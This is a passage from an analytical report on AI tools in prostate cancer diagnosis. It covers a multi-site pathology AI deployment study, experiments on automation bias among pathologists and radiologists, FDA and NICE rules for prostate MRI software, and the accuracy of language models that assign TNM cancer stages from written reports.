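| Cases with extra stains, without AI | 39% | 26% | 40% |
| Cases with extra stains, with AI | 24% | 14% | 21% |
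| Adjusted odds ratio for extra stains (95% interval) | 0.50 (0.35–0.71) | 0.43 (0.23–0.82) | 0.33 (0.17–0.62) |

Only site A had a clear reduction in turnaround. It had connected the AI directly to its laboratory system and had the most study cases. At site B, a second pathologist re-reports every case before the treatment meeting, and that schedule largely determines turnaround. At site C, chance could explain the reduction, and only two pathologists took part in both phases.

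The fall in extra staining is more convincing because it happened at all three sites, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. Pathologists gained experience over the two years, and the patients changed too. At site A, the share of biopsies taken through the skin under local anaesthetic fell from 51% to 33%. The analysis adjusted for the diagnosis but not for the type of biopsy.

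Ordering fewer stains saves money, but it helps patients only if the skipped stains were unnecessary. Nobody later stained the cases that pathologists had signed out without them. If a pathologist saw a doubtful gland, noticed that the AI had not flagged it and called the case benign, the skipped stain would have counted as a saving.

There is some reason to worry that pathologists will rely too much on the absence of a flag. In the survey at the end of the study, the eight pathologists who replied ranked support for a benign diagnosis as the AI's most useful function, and all eight were confident that most cases without a flag would prove benign. In phase 3, two of the 54 cases without a flag were ultimately diagnosed as cancer and nine as ASAP, which the software is not trained to identify separately.

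The AI also seemed more accurate in phase 4. At sites A and B together, it left 43 of 65 benign cases unflagged in phase 3 (66%) and 88 of 101 in phase 4 (87%). Browning and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the small number of benign cases, but at site A the 95% intervals for the two phases don't overlap.

The rise could be due to different patients, or to pathologists agreeing with the AI's output more often when they saw it first. The study counted the final report as the correct answer, so any influence the AI had on that report would make the AI look more accurate. The study can't separate these explanations because in phase 4 nobody recorded what the pathologist thought before opening the output.

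The two main benefits in the paper therefore come from different ways of working. The second read, with its compulsory reviews, produced the corrected reports, and the concurrent read saved time. Browning and colleagues combine these benefits when they estimate that the AI could improve 3,000 to 5,000 reports a year in the UK and save patients 100,000 days of waiting. A hospital that adopts the concurrent read can't assume it will also get the corrections, and one that adopts the second read may need more pathologist time.

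### What "safe" meant

The study shows that three hospitals could run the software in their IT systems with few interruptions while specialists remained responsible for every report. It provides much less evidence about harm to patients, although the University of Oxford announced the results under the headline *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis*.

Part of the reassurance is that the mix of diagnoses and grades did not differ significantly between phases 1 and 4. Browning and colleagues describe this as equivalence, but a non-significant result in a small sample can hide a real change. At site C, for example, Grade Group 4 cancers rose from three to eight, out of 76 cancers in each phase, and the overall test was still not significant. The comparison would also miss errors that cancel out, such as ten grades wrongly raised and ten wrongly lowered.

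The study had no independent reference diagnosis, did not systematically record technical failures, and did not follow patients to see whether their cancer spread or killed them. Even if follow-up of all 604 patients in phase 4 had found no harm from AI-related errors, the true rate of such harm could still be about one in 200.

*A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) deals with safety more directly. It maps how one of the hospitals used the software and looks for hazards at each step. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular place. NHS clinical safety standards in England require one for health IT systems. Mapping how a hospital uses the software can reveal hazards that the manufacturer could not foresee, such as a conflict with another hospital system.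 But it relies on people imagining what might go wrong, and it can't replace counting the problems that actually occurred.

The UK government funded Articulate Pro, but Paige helped to design the study and write the main paper. Two of the paper's 34 authors worked for Paige, as did two of the seven people who wrote the safety case. Browning and colleagues state that the company took no part in analysing or interpreting the data. Company involvement is common in such studies, and the paper reports several unflattering results, including site C's difficulties and the low agreement on grades. Still, a hospital deciding whether to buy the software would benefit from a study that Paige did not help to design.

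The other reason for caution is that the pathologists were specialists. Browning and colleagues point out that general pathologists might benefit more from AI, as Paige's US reader study suggests. But experiments with planted or naturally occurring AI errors suggest that less experienced readers are also more likely to follow incorrect advice.

### When the AI is wrong

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology staff, nearly all pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images. Laboratories need this figure to know whether a sample contains enough tumour for genetic testing. The participants first worked alone and then, at least two weeks later, saw the same images with an AI estimate. The AI was a real program that was accurate on about half of the images.

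Rosbach and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of a 25% threshold. In 38 of 560 AI-assisted readings (7%), a participant who had been right without the AI switched to its wrong answer. In 29 readings, the AI corrected a participant's mistake. The AI therefore caused more errors than it fixed by this measure, although estimates moved closer to the truth on average.

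The 7% is a share of all readings, including those in which the AI was right and could not mislead anyone. The rate must have been higher among readings in which the participant was initially right and the AI was wrong. But people's estimates vary from day to day, and some of the 38 might have switched without the AI. A group that repeated the task unaided would have shown how many.

Half of the readings had a ten-second countdown. Time pressure didn't make wrong switches more common, but it raised their average error from 19 to 28 percentage points. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

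In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to cancer grading. Eight pathologists read 115 biopsies of the larynx with and without AI, in random order, and sorted them into normal tissue, two grades of precancerous change and invasive cancer. With AI, they recognised 89% of the invasive cancers, compared with 83% without it, or about 19 more in 312 readings.

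They still missed 35, and in 19 of those readings the AI was also wrong. In five of the 19, the same pathologist had correctly diagnosed the cancer without AI. The software had shown a low-confidence warning next to all of its wrong answers in these cases, but the less experienced pathologists followed them anyway. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues propose a pop-up alert but did not test it.

Radiology experiments have found larger effects, mostly in less experienced readers:

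| Experiment | What readers saw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, 2025 | Brain scans on which AI had marked aneurysms that weren't there | Inexperienced readers rated 23% of these scans as unremarkable, down from 63% without AI. Very experienced readers stayed at 63% |
| *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 2026 | Breast imaging cases with deliberately wrong risk estimates | Trainees chose the right management in 67% of readings, compared with 84% when the estimates were right |
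| *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, 2025 | X-ray examinations, with an opinion recorded before and after AI | When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students |

Participants in the X-ray study committed to an answer first, as in a second read, yet some still abandoned correct answers. A second read keeps the first opinion on record, but it doesn't stop the reader from changing it for the worse. Articulate Pro adds protection by requiring a stain or another opinion when there is a disagreement, although this takes more time.

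Even experienced readers can be misled by incorrect AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* summarises an earlier mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The first ten suggestions were always correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the system before it began to make mistakes. A good grading program could build the same trust over months of use.

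However, second readers in a 2026 breast screening study, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion when it came from AI than from a colleague. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% compared with 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms.

None of these experiments measured how often pathologists accept a wrong Gleason grade. In most, readers saw far more errors than a good program would make, and no patient was waiting for the result, so the exact percentages won't apply in a hospital. But several groups of qualified readers abandoned correct answers, so a pathologist's signature alone doesn't show that human oversight worked.

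### Recording the opinion before and after AI

To find out whether oversight worked, a later reviewer has to know what the pathologist thought before seeing the AI's output. In one case from site A, the pathologist first chose Grade Group 5, the AI and a colleague both gave 4, and the signed report gave 3. Someone who saw only the report would not know that anyone had disagreed.

Partial records can also mislead. In another case, the pathologist first gave a grade of 3, the AI gave 4, and the final report gave 2. A reviewer might think the pathologist had confidently overruled the software by two grades if the record held only the AI's grade and the final one, or had followed its advice if it held only the pathologist's first grade and the final one.

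Articulate Pro's database locked the first report, stored times and traced what users did. A hospital could keep a shorter version in its own records:

| What to record | What a reviewer could learn |
|---|---|
| The first diagnosis and Grade Group, locked with the time | What the pathologist thought without the output |
| Any stain or second opinion the pathologist would order next | Whether the first answer was final or relied on the AI as a check |
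| When the pathologist first opened the AI's output | Whether the first opinion really came first |
| The output shown, with the software version and slide | What could have influenced the pathologist |
| Later stains and opinions, and what the colleague could see | Whether the review was independent |
| The final grade and the reason for any change | Whether new evidence or just the AI's answer caused the change |

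The second row would have helped with the tiny Grade Group 1 cancer. The pathologist's locked answer was "benign", but a note that they were considering a stain would have shown that the answer was provisional. A reviewer might then not have credited the AI with finding a cancer that the pathologist had already noticed.

The third row depends on when the pathologist opened the output, which may be hours after the software produced it. In the workflow that Jia and colleagues describe, pathologists click an "AI button" to see the results, so the system could log the time of the click. If a pathologist enters a grade at 10:05 and clicks at 10:07, the grade was independent of that result. If the pathologist clicks first, a form can't recover the opinion they would have formed alone, and asking them afterwards is a poor substitute because they already know the AI's answer.

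A full second read for every case may be too slow, as site C found, but much of the extra work there came from detailed data entry and compulsory reviews. Entering one Grade Group before opening the AI's output would take seconds. A hospital could ask for this on every cancer and require reviews only for disagreements that could change treatment, such as those between Grade Groups 2 and 3. Or it could use the concurrent read for most cases and, in a random tenth of them, hide the output until the pathologist has recorded a grade. The hospital could then measure how often pathologists in that sample change their grades after seeing the AI's, and an independent panel could check whether the changes were right.

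Hospitals would also need to decide who can see the first opinions. A pathologist who expects a manager to count every changed grade has a reason to choose cautious answers or avoid correcting a mistake. Pathologists would be more likely to give honest first opinions if hospitals used the records to find faults in the process and opened individual cases only for clinical review.

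## Prostate MRI software: US device rules and the NICE appraisal

The hypothetical 62-year-old had an MRI scan before the urologist took any tissue, so software that reads MRI can affect his care before a pathologist sees a slide. An error at this point can also be harder to catch than a pathologist's error, which a colleague can find by re-reading the archived slide. If the radiologist and the software both overlook a tumour on the scan, the man may not have a biopsy, and there would be no slide to re-read.

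### What a prostate MRI shows and what the software reports

Before a biopsy, the radiologist looks for suspicious areas and scores them. The usual system is PI-RADS (Prostate Imaging Reporting and Data System), which runs from 1 (clinically significant cancer is very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). "Clinically significant" usually means Grade Group 2 or higher. Many British radiologists instead use a Likert scale, which has the same five steps but relies more on their overall judgement. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect prostate cancer on MRI* (2026), the scope for its appraisal, uses a cut-off of 3 on either scale. Doctors normally offer a biopsy to men who score 3 or higher and aim some of the needles at the suspicious area.

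Once a biopsy has confirmed cancer, the radiologist can use the scan to look for signs of a T3 tumour, such as a break in the capsule or growth into the seminal vesicles. A PI-RADS score can't replace this assessment, because a highly suspicious area scores 5 instead of 4 if it measures at least 1.5 centimetres or clearly extends beyond the gland. A score of 5 could therefore mean a large T2 tumour or a T3 one.

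Current software mostly helps find and score suspicious areas. The table compares two FDA-cleared products, using the outputs listed in the FDA's clearance documents for the newer one, DeepHealth ProstateAI.

| | DeepHealth ProstateAI | ProstatID |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious areas | Outlined in colour | Marked on the images |
| Level of suspicion | Low, moderate or high | Likelihood scores and a suggested PI-RADS-style score for the scan |
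| Volumes | Not listed | Prostate and suspicious areas |
| Grade Group | Not listed | Not listed |
| T, N or M category | Not listed | Not listed |

DeepHealth ProstateAI can outline an area that extends out of the prostate, so a radiologist may see a coloured patch crossing the edge of the gland, but the program doesn't report this as growth through the capsule. DeepHealth also sells a wider package that includes the program. According to *FDA Clears Emerging AI Software Application for Prostate MRI* (Hall, 2026), the package calculates PSA density (PSA divided by prostate volume) and produces reports in PI-RADS format.

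### What 21 CFR 892.2060 requires

US rules distinguish between software that rates a suspicious area and software that also finds it. 21 CFR 892.2060 covers programs that characterise lesions already identified on a scan. The category dates from a July 2017 order, which FDA (2020) later added to the Code of Federal Regulations. Such a program can't alert a radiologist to an overlooked tumour, but it can lead them to dismiss one they had correctly noticed.

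Programs that search the scan themselves come under 21 CFR 892.2090. FDA's *Product Classification* defines them as software that detects, locates and characterises lesions suspicious for cancer. DeepHealth ProstateAI comes under this rule, although a buyer could easily assume that the separate rule on "lesions suspicious of cancer" applied to it.

The special controls in *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* (eCFR, 892.2060) require the manufacturer to describe its algorithm and to test both the software alone and readers who use it. The manufacturer must specify the test protocols in advance and show that the device "improves reader performance" in the intended population. The rule for Paige Prostate and Ibex's program requires only performance that the FDA finds acceptable.

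Section 892.2060 doesn't set a minimum improvement, so a large enough study could show a statistically significant gain that is too small to matter to patients. The rule also doesn't specify which measure has to improve, so a manufacturer might show a better overall score even if radiologists using the software recommended more unnecessary biopsies.

The test set must contain enough cases from important subgroups to estimate performance in each. The label has to describe the patients, the reading procedure, the compatible scanners and the situations in which the software may fail. It must also summarise results by relevant factors, and the regulation gives disease stage as an example. That breakdown could show that a program finds T3 tumours more reliably than small T2 ones, but not whether it can tell T3 from T2.

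### The evidence for DeepHealth ProstateAI

The FDA cleared DeepHealth ProstateAI, made by the Dutch company Quantib, on 29 April 2026 through the 510(k) route, with ProstatID as the predicate. The software is for men aged 40 or over. Radiologists use it as a concurrent read, which creates a risk of automation bias.

The program analyses T2-weighted images, which show anatomy, and diffusion images, which show how freely water moves through tissue. Water usually moves less freely in dense tumour. The program doesn't use contrast-enhanced images, and the radiologist must still interpret those when available. It also needs an outline of the prostate from another cleared program, so an error in that outline could affect the result.

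Quantib trained the software on about 3,200 scans from six institutions and tested it on 250 others from multiple sites. According to DeepHealth, 12 readers took part in the reader study. Their average AUC-LROC score rose from 0.626 without the software to 0.724 with it.

An ordinary AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen scan with cancer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen scan without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The LROC version also requires the reader to mark the cancer's location correctly. The gain therefore means that readers met both conditions in roughly 98 more of every 1,000 such pairs. The software alone had an ordinary AUC of 0.819, which can't be compared with the readers' lower scores because an ordinary AUC doesn't require a correct location.

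Another product, Prostate MR AI, produced a smaller gain. When twelve radiologists read 340 cases, the software raised a related measure of how well they located cancers by 0.030 to 0.035, according to Innolitics' *Prostate MR AI (VA10A)*. Different cases and scoring methods could account for much of the difference between the two products' results.

The public summary for DeepHealth ProstateAI gives neither the readers' sensitivity nor their specificity, so a hospital can't work out how many more cancers its radiologists might find or how many more men might have an unnecessary biopsy. The summary says the results support use in diverse patients and on different scanners, but it gives no figures for either. It also omits the acceptance criteria.

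It does show how often each suspicion category contained cancer:

| Category | Design target for likelihood of cancer | Cases with confirmed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% or less | 10% |
| Moderate | Between 20% and 80% | 46% |
| High | 80% or more | 86% |

After a moderate result, the chance of cancer is close to even. The other two results are more useful, but their figures depend on how common cancer was in the test set, which the summary doesn't include. If half of the men had cancer, a figure of 86% would fall to about 72%, below the design target, in a clinic where 30% have it. This assumes the software works equally well in both places.

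"Cancer" here includes Grade Group 1, so an area that the software marks in red as likely cancer may not be aggressive. Quantib argues that finding Grade Group 1 disease is clinically useful because it lets men start active surveillance. But many of these cancers would never have caused harm, and some men will choose surgery or radiotherapy once they know about them. A study that counts every detected Grade Group 1 cancer as a success can make the software look more beneficial than it is.

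### Permission to sell and a reason to buy

The FDA cleared DeepHealth ProstateAI because it was substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. The agency didn't have to decide whether the software was worth its price or whether a hospital would help more patients by hiring another radiologist.

In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates the sale of medical software, and NICE makes recommendations about its use in the NHS. A NICE recommendation doesn't replace regulatory approval. According to the Society of Radiographers' *NICE publishes new guidance on use of AI*, hospitals could use the four fracture-detection programs NICE recommended only if they also had that approval.

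The scope for the prostate appraisal refers to products that have appropriate approval for use in the UK. NICE assessed seven and recommended five.

### The draft guidance of October 2026

NICE published its draft guidance on 23 October 2026, according to Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to NICE draft guidance and evidence generation plan*. The draft recommends Pi (Prostate Intelligence), ProstatID, QP-Prostate, DeepHealth Prostate and AI-Rad Companion Prostate MR. pharmaphorum's *Five AI tools to spot prostate cancer backed for NHS use* reports that the NHS could fund and use these tools for two years while hospitals and companies collect more evidence. The draft calls for more research on the other two, hProstate and mdProstate.

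The guidance does not appear to be final. In June, NICE planned to publish a draft in August and the final version on 12 November, but the draft came out about ten weeks late. NICE then opened it for comments, and Healthcare Today's *NICE recommends AI tools to help spot prostate cancer* (2026) still called it a draft on 2 December. The list of products and the conditions could still change.

The NICE appraisal is an early-use assessment, which NICE uses for technologies that could meet a national need but lack evidence. The assessment plan (McCool, Varghese and colleagues, 2026) limited the population to men who had not yet had a biopsy, so the recommendation doesn't cover software that stages a known cancer or monitors men on surveillance.

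Radiologists would still review every scan and the AI's results before any decision about the patient. This safeguard is sensible but limits the time the software can save. A radiologist who reads the whole scan and then checks three coloured areas may take longer than before. The software is more likely to save time if it helps with measurements and reports, or puts urgent scans at the front of the queue.

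NICE's case for the tools starts with a shortage of radiologists and rising demand for scans. Accuracy also varies with the radiologist's expertise, and wrong readings add the cost of repeat scans, unnecessary biopsies and late diagnoses. Software could pay for itself by preventing some of these. If it cost £15 a scan and a biopsy cost £750 (both invented prices), avoiding one biopsy in every 50 scans would cover its cost. One extra biopsy in every 50 scans would double the cost to £30 a scan, although that might still be worthwhile if the biopsies found dangerous cancers early.

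During the two years, all five products would have to show their accuracy in routine use. NICE also wants evidence on the number of biopsies, waits for biopsy and diagnosis, radiologists' capacity and workflow, and patient outcomes. In the Science Media Centre's roundup, Prabhakar Rajan, a urologist at Queen Mary University of London, welcomed AI's potential but warned that good detection does not necessarily lead to better outcomes. He also wants to know whether the tools reduce overdiagnosis of slow-growing tumours and work equally well for different groups of patients.

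Two years may be long enough to count biopsies and measure waiting times, but it is far too short to show whether the software prevents metastasis or death. If hospitals compare only final reports from before and after they introduce the software, they won't know what radiologists thought before seeing its output. Articulate Pro's concurrent read had the same problem with pathologists. Radiologists could avoid this in a sample of cases by recording a PI-RADS or Likert score before they look at the software's output.

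NICE's committee thought the tools might help most in hospitals that lack specialist expertise. NICE's *Equality and health inequality impact assessment* (2026) also considers places without specialist prostate radiologists, and warns that software may not work as well for groups under-represented in its development. However, in several of the automation bias experiments, less experienced readers were the most likely to follow wrong advice. Staff at hospitals without this expertise may therefore be the least able to notice the software's mistakes, so the evidence should include results from those hospitals as well as specialist centres.

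### How accurate is it outside the company's test set?

*AI-powered prostate cancer detection* tested Pi, one of the five products, on 252 patients from six sites and compared it with radiologists supported by a multidisciplinary team. Per patient, Pi was non-inferior to them at detecting cancers of Grade Group 2 or above, meaning it was not worse by more than a margin set for the study. This is a demanding comparison, since many scans in routine practice are read by one radiologist without that support.

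The reference standard was weaker because men with negative scans often had no biopsy and were assumed to have no significant cancer. Suppose radiologists clear 100 men without a biopsy and eight of them have significant cancer. If Pi flags five of the eight, those five count as false alarms instead of detected cancers. The other three count as correct negatives for both Pi and the radiologists. Sensitivity therefore looks too high for both, and the comparison favours the radiologists.

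PARADIGM, a trial led from University College London, addresses part of this problem. According to the trial record on Syfrah, the AI and a radiologist read each scan separately, and the radiologist then writes a combined report. Doctors take targeted biopsies from any area that either found suspicious, so areas flagged only by the AI also get tested. About 30% of men are expected to have a clear scan and a low risk of cancer. They won't have a biopsy, so the trial could miss cancers in that group. HospiMedica's *AI tool tested for detecting clinically significant prostate cancer on MRI* reports that the researchers consider such trials essential before the software enters routine use.

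The NHS began trying Pi without waiting for PARADIGM or NICE. Digital Health's *NHS AI trial to diagnose prostate cancer up to a month faster* (2025) describes a pilot, funded by NHS England, of 10,000 scans at up to 15 hospitals. A pilot of that size could provide good evidence on waiting times, and also on accuracy if hospitals follow up men whose scans looked clear.

Accuracy also depends on why a man is having the scan. In October, *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI and Unassisted Radiologist* (Hall, 2026) reported an AUC of 89% for an AI model that an international study tested on external data. In December, *Can an Emerging AI Software for Prostate MRI Offer Consistent Performance* (Hall, 2026) reported an AUC of 81.3% for software tested on 600 patients, with a significantly lower figure for men on active surveillance. The two overall figures may differ because the patients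 differed, so they are a poor way to choose between programs.

The result for surveillance matters more to a hospital. Men under surveillance have already been diagnosed with cancer, so the radiologist needs to know whether it has become more aggressive. Programs such as DeepHealth ProstateAI estimate the likelihood that a patient has any cancer, which his doctor already knows. A tool bought for first scans may therefore not work for follow-up.

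### Why detection studies can't validate a T stage

Software could detect every tumour on a set of scans and still be unable to distinguish T2 tumours, which are confined to the prostate, from T3 tumours, which have grown beyond it. DeepHealth's studies measured how well readers and software found cancer, and the Pi study measured detection of Grade Group 2 or above cancer. None of these studies produced a sensitivity or specificity for growth beyond the gland.

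The outlines that DeepHealth ProstateAI draws are too approximate to serve as a substitute. Their average overlap with the reference outlines, measured by the Dice coefficient, was 0.535. At that overlap, two outlines that each enclosed one millilitre would share only about half a millilitre. The edges were 1.6 millimetres apart on average. That may be accurate enough to aim a biopsy needle, but a tumour that has just broken through the capsule may extend no more than 1.6 millimetres beyond it.

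A proper test of staging would use scans from men who later had their prostates removed, so that a pathologist could check whether the tumour had crossed the capsule. Radiologists would stage the same scans for comparison. The study would include too few men with obviously advanced tumours, because surgeons operate on them less often. It should report results for growth through the capsule and growth into the seminal vesicles separately, since a program might recognise one much better than the other.

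Suppose such a study included 100 men, 25 of them with T3 tumours, and the software had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 85%. It would find 15 of the T3 tumours, miss 10, and wrongly label about 11 of the other 75 men as T3. If a clinician copied those labels into the American risk table, although it doesn't accept MRI for the T category, all 11 would be classed as high-risk. Those who chose radiotherapy could then be given 18 to 36 months of hormone suppression for tumours that were still confined to the prostate.

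## Language models that assign a TNM stage from written reports

A radiologist who sees a tumour growing beyond the prostate normally describes it in the report, so software can also work out a stage from the report alone. Large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, can propose T, N and M categories from a report. In the United States, whether the FDA reviews the software can depend on whether it uses text or images.

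### One lymph node in a lung cancer report

The model first has to find the relevant facts, such as the tumour's size and which lymph nodes contain cancer, and turn them into T, N and M categories. It then looks up that combination in the staging manual's table to get the stage group.

Suppose a PET-CT report describes a 2.4-centimetre tumour in a patient's right lung. One sentence halfway down mentions an enlarged, probably cancerous lymph node beside the windpipe on the same side, but the conclusion mentions only the tumour and the absence of distant metastases. A lung tumour of this size is usually T1c, and a cancerous node in that position is classified as N2. A model that relies on the conclusion will miss the node and record N0.

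| What the model takes from the report | Stage, eighth edition | Stage, ninth edition |
|---|---|---|
| T1c, no affected nodes, M0 | IA3 | IA3 |
| T1c, one affected group of nodes beside the windpipe, M0 | IIIA | IIB |
| T1c, two affected groups of nodes in the same area, M0 | IIIA | IIIA |

Doctors usually treat stage IA3 with surgery alone, or with focused radiotherapy if the patient can't have an operation. If they knew about the node, they would normally sample it first and also consider drug treatment. The patient could therefore have surgery too early because of the missed sentence.

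The stage also depends on the edition of TNM used. The ninth edition, which replaced the eighth for lung cancer in 2025, divides N2 by whether cancer has reached one group of nodes or several. This changes the patient's stage from IIIA to IIB. The old table may appear far more often in a language model's training text, so the model could extract every finding correctly and still give an outdated stage.

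One solution is to use the language model only to extract the facts, and have an ordinary program apply the staging table from a named edition. A hospital could then change the table without retraining the model, but it would have to check that the model extracts everything the new table requires. For example, if the system had stored only "N2" for past patients, the hospital couldn't tell from those records which patients had more than one affected group of nodes.

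### Copying a stage and working one out

Some reports state the stage. A pathologist may end a report on a removed lung with "pT1c pN2", and the model only has to copy it. But pathology reports don't always include the stage, according to *Cancer Type, Stage and Prognosis Assessment from Pathology Reports using LLMs* (2025). Imaging reports rarely do, according to *Augmenting Large Language Model With Prompt Engineering and Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a lung cancer study. When a report doesn't state the stage, the model has to apply the staging criteria itself.

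Validation studies should report accuracy separately for copying a stage stated in the report and for inferring one that isn't stated. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time when it copies a stage and 70% when it infers one. If 800 of 1,000 test reports state the stage, its overall accuracy is 93%. In a hospital where only 200 of 1,000 reports state it, its accuracy would be 76%. Testers can also delete the stated stage from some reports to see whether the model can infer it from the rest.

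A model that copies the stage written in a report can copy the wrong one, because a follow-up report may quote the stage of an earlier cancer or a stage based on an old edition of the TNM system. The model also has to distinguish a clinical stage, assigned before treatment, from a pathological stage, based on removed tissue.

### How accurate the models are

*Commercial large language models for oral cavity cancer staging* tested five models (ChatGPT 4.1, 5.0 and 5.4, Gemini 3.1 and DeepSeek V3.2) on 104 MRI reports that described mouth cancers. Two members of a cancer team staged the same reports, and the researchers compared all the answers with a reference stage.

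| | Five language models | Two specialists |
|---|---|---|
| T category correct | 54.8–76.0% | 74.0–76.9% |
| N category correct | 63.5–88.5% | 76.9–77.9% |
| Overall stage correct | 53.8–80.8% | 68.3–71.2% |

The best model got the overall stage right in 84 of the 104 cases, more often than either specialist, but the models did not consistently outperform the specialists. With so few reports, the best model's true accuracy could be between about 72% and 87%. DeepSeek generally did worse than the others, and the newest ChatGPT was not significantly better than the two older versions.

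The specialists got about three in ten overall stages wrong, which suggests that the reports often left out information they needed or left room for judgement. A better language model can't recover a finding that the radiologist didn't record.

The best score for overall stage was higher than the best score for the T category, because a wrong category doesn't always change the stage group. Under the eighth edition, for example, a mouth cancer with N2 nodes is stage IVA whether the tumour is T1 or T4a. But the surgeon needs to know which it is, because a T4a tumour may have grown into the jawbone. A tool that scores well on overall stage can therefore still give the surgeon the wrong T category.

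Accuracy for the M category can be misleading when few patients have metastases. If eight of 100 patients have them, a program that always assigns M0 is right 92% of the time but misses all eight. A study should report how many of the patients with metastases the model identified.

In *Beyond Reporting*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet assigned the correct T category for 35 of 38 MRI reports (92%) on nasopharyngeal cancer, which starts behind the nose. With so few reports, the true figure could be below 80%. In all three errors the assigned category was too high. The model called one T2 tumour T3, another T2 tumour T4, and a T3 tumour T4. Such errors could lead to more intensive treatment than the patient needs.

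The study also tested whether the model could detect omissions in reports. Across the 38 reports, radiologists had not commented on 208 structures that would have raised the T category if the tumour had invaded them. The model flagged 81 of these and raised 127 false alarms, more than three per report. A doctor who relied on its flags would have missed most of the omissions, so the absence of a flag is not good evidence that a report is complete.

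Fujisawa, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Automated Tumor, Node, Metastasis Staging and Resectability Assessment*, also tested for missing information, using 101 Japanese CT reports on pancreatic cancer. Their reference standard was a radiologist's interpretation of the same reports. This is a fair test of how well a model reads reports, but if a report had missed a liver metastasis, the model and the reference could agree and both be wrong.

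Shao, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on 10,677 breast pathology reports that experts had checked. In *Multi-Task LLM with LoRA Fine-Tuning for Automated Cancer Staging and Biomarker Extraction*, they report a much higher score, a macro F1 of 0.976 out of 1. An F1 score combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and the macro version gives rare categories the same weight as common ones.

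The 97.6% figure covers tumour grade and biomarkers as well as stage, so it isn't the share of patients the model staged correctly. If the model got T, N and M each right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all three right for only about 91% of patients. Breast pathology reports also tend to give the tumour's measured size and the number of affected nodes, so they are easier to stage from than a radiologist's description of a mouth cancer.

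Language models can also give different answers to the same question. Xu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Evaluating large language models for automated TNM staging from PET-CT reports* by running each of three ChatGPT models three times on reports from 552 patients with six types of cancer. Scanning a slide repeatedly is the equivalent test for a grading program. They compared the models with five junior radiologists, who are easier to outperform than the specialists in the mouth cancer study.

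Their reference stages came from two senior radiologists who used the eighth edition of the American system, even for lung cancer. Fujisawa and colleagues used the eighth edition of the Japanese classification. A model that did well in either study would need another test before a hospital used it with a newer edition. The most useful test cases would be those whose stage changed between editions, like the lung patient with one affected group of nodes.

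*Large language model ensemble for automated TNM staging from radiology reports* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines several models. This can correct an occasional error by one model, but not an error they all make. *Automated Esophageal Cancer Staging From Free-Text Radiology Reports* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2025) compares clinicians with three models that a hospital can run on its own computers. Running a model locally lets a hospital keep patients' reports in-house and decide when the model changes, so its validation won't become outdated without warning.

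### Where US device law draws the line

In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some software from the legal definition of a medical device. Decision-support software falls outside the definition if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not take in or analyse medical images, the raw signals that diagnostic tests produce, or readings from equipment that measures the body continuously or repeatedly.
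2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It is intended to support or give recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The current interpretation is in FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency issued on 6 January and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January. It replaced a 2022 version. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics, including the current chair of the Senate's health committee, thought the 2022 version had added conditions the law didn't contain.

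Under the guidance, pathology slides count as medical images, while a radiologist's written report counts as medical information. A program that measures a lung tumour on a CT scan therefore fails the first criterion, but one that reads "2.4 cm" in the report can meet it. The College of American Pathologists' *FDA Publishes Guidance on AI and Clinical Support Software* notes that most predictive AI in pathology stays under FDA oversight because slides count as images.

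The third criterion is harder for a staging tool to meet because, in the FDA's view, software fails it by giving one specific diagnostic answer instead of options. Since January, however, the agency has said it won't enforce the device rules if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Such software is still legally a device, but the company doesn't have to submit it for review.

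The FDA gives an example close to staging: software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a proposed summary for a professional to review, revise and finalise. The summary includes a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines. The FDA wouldn't enforce the device rules against this software unless it also analysed the image.

There is a good case for treating a staging tool the same way, because the manual gives one correct stage for a given set of facts. But the FDA's example assumes that the findings are in the text. If a report doesn't mention the lymph nodes, the correct answer may be that the stage is unknown, or that it is one of two stages. A tool that always gives a single stage would hide that uncertainty.

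For the fourth criterion, the guidance recommends that companies explain in plain language how they developed and tested the software, what data they used and how it performed. The output should also tell the clinician about missing information. Software that uses only text can still be a device. In one of the FDA's examples, software suggests follow-up options from a patient's records and mammography report. The FDA treats it as a device because the doctor can't see which information the software considered or what influenced its recommendations.

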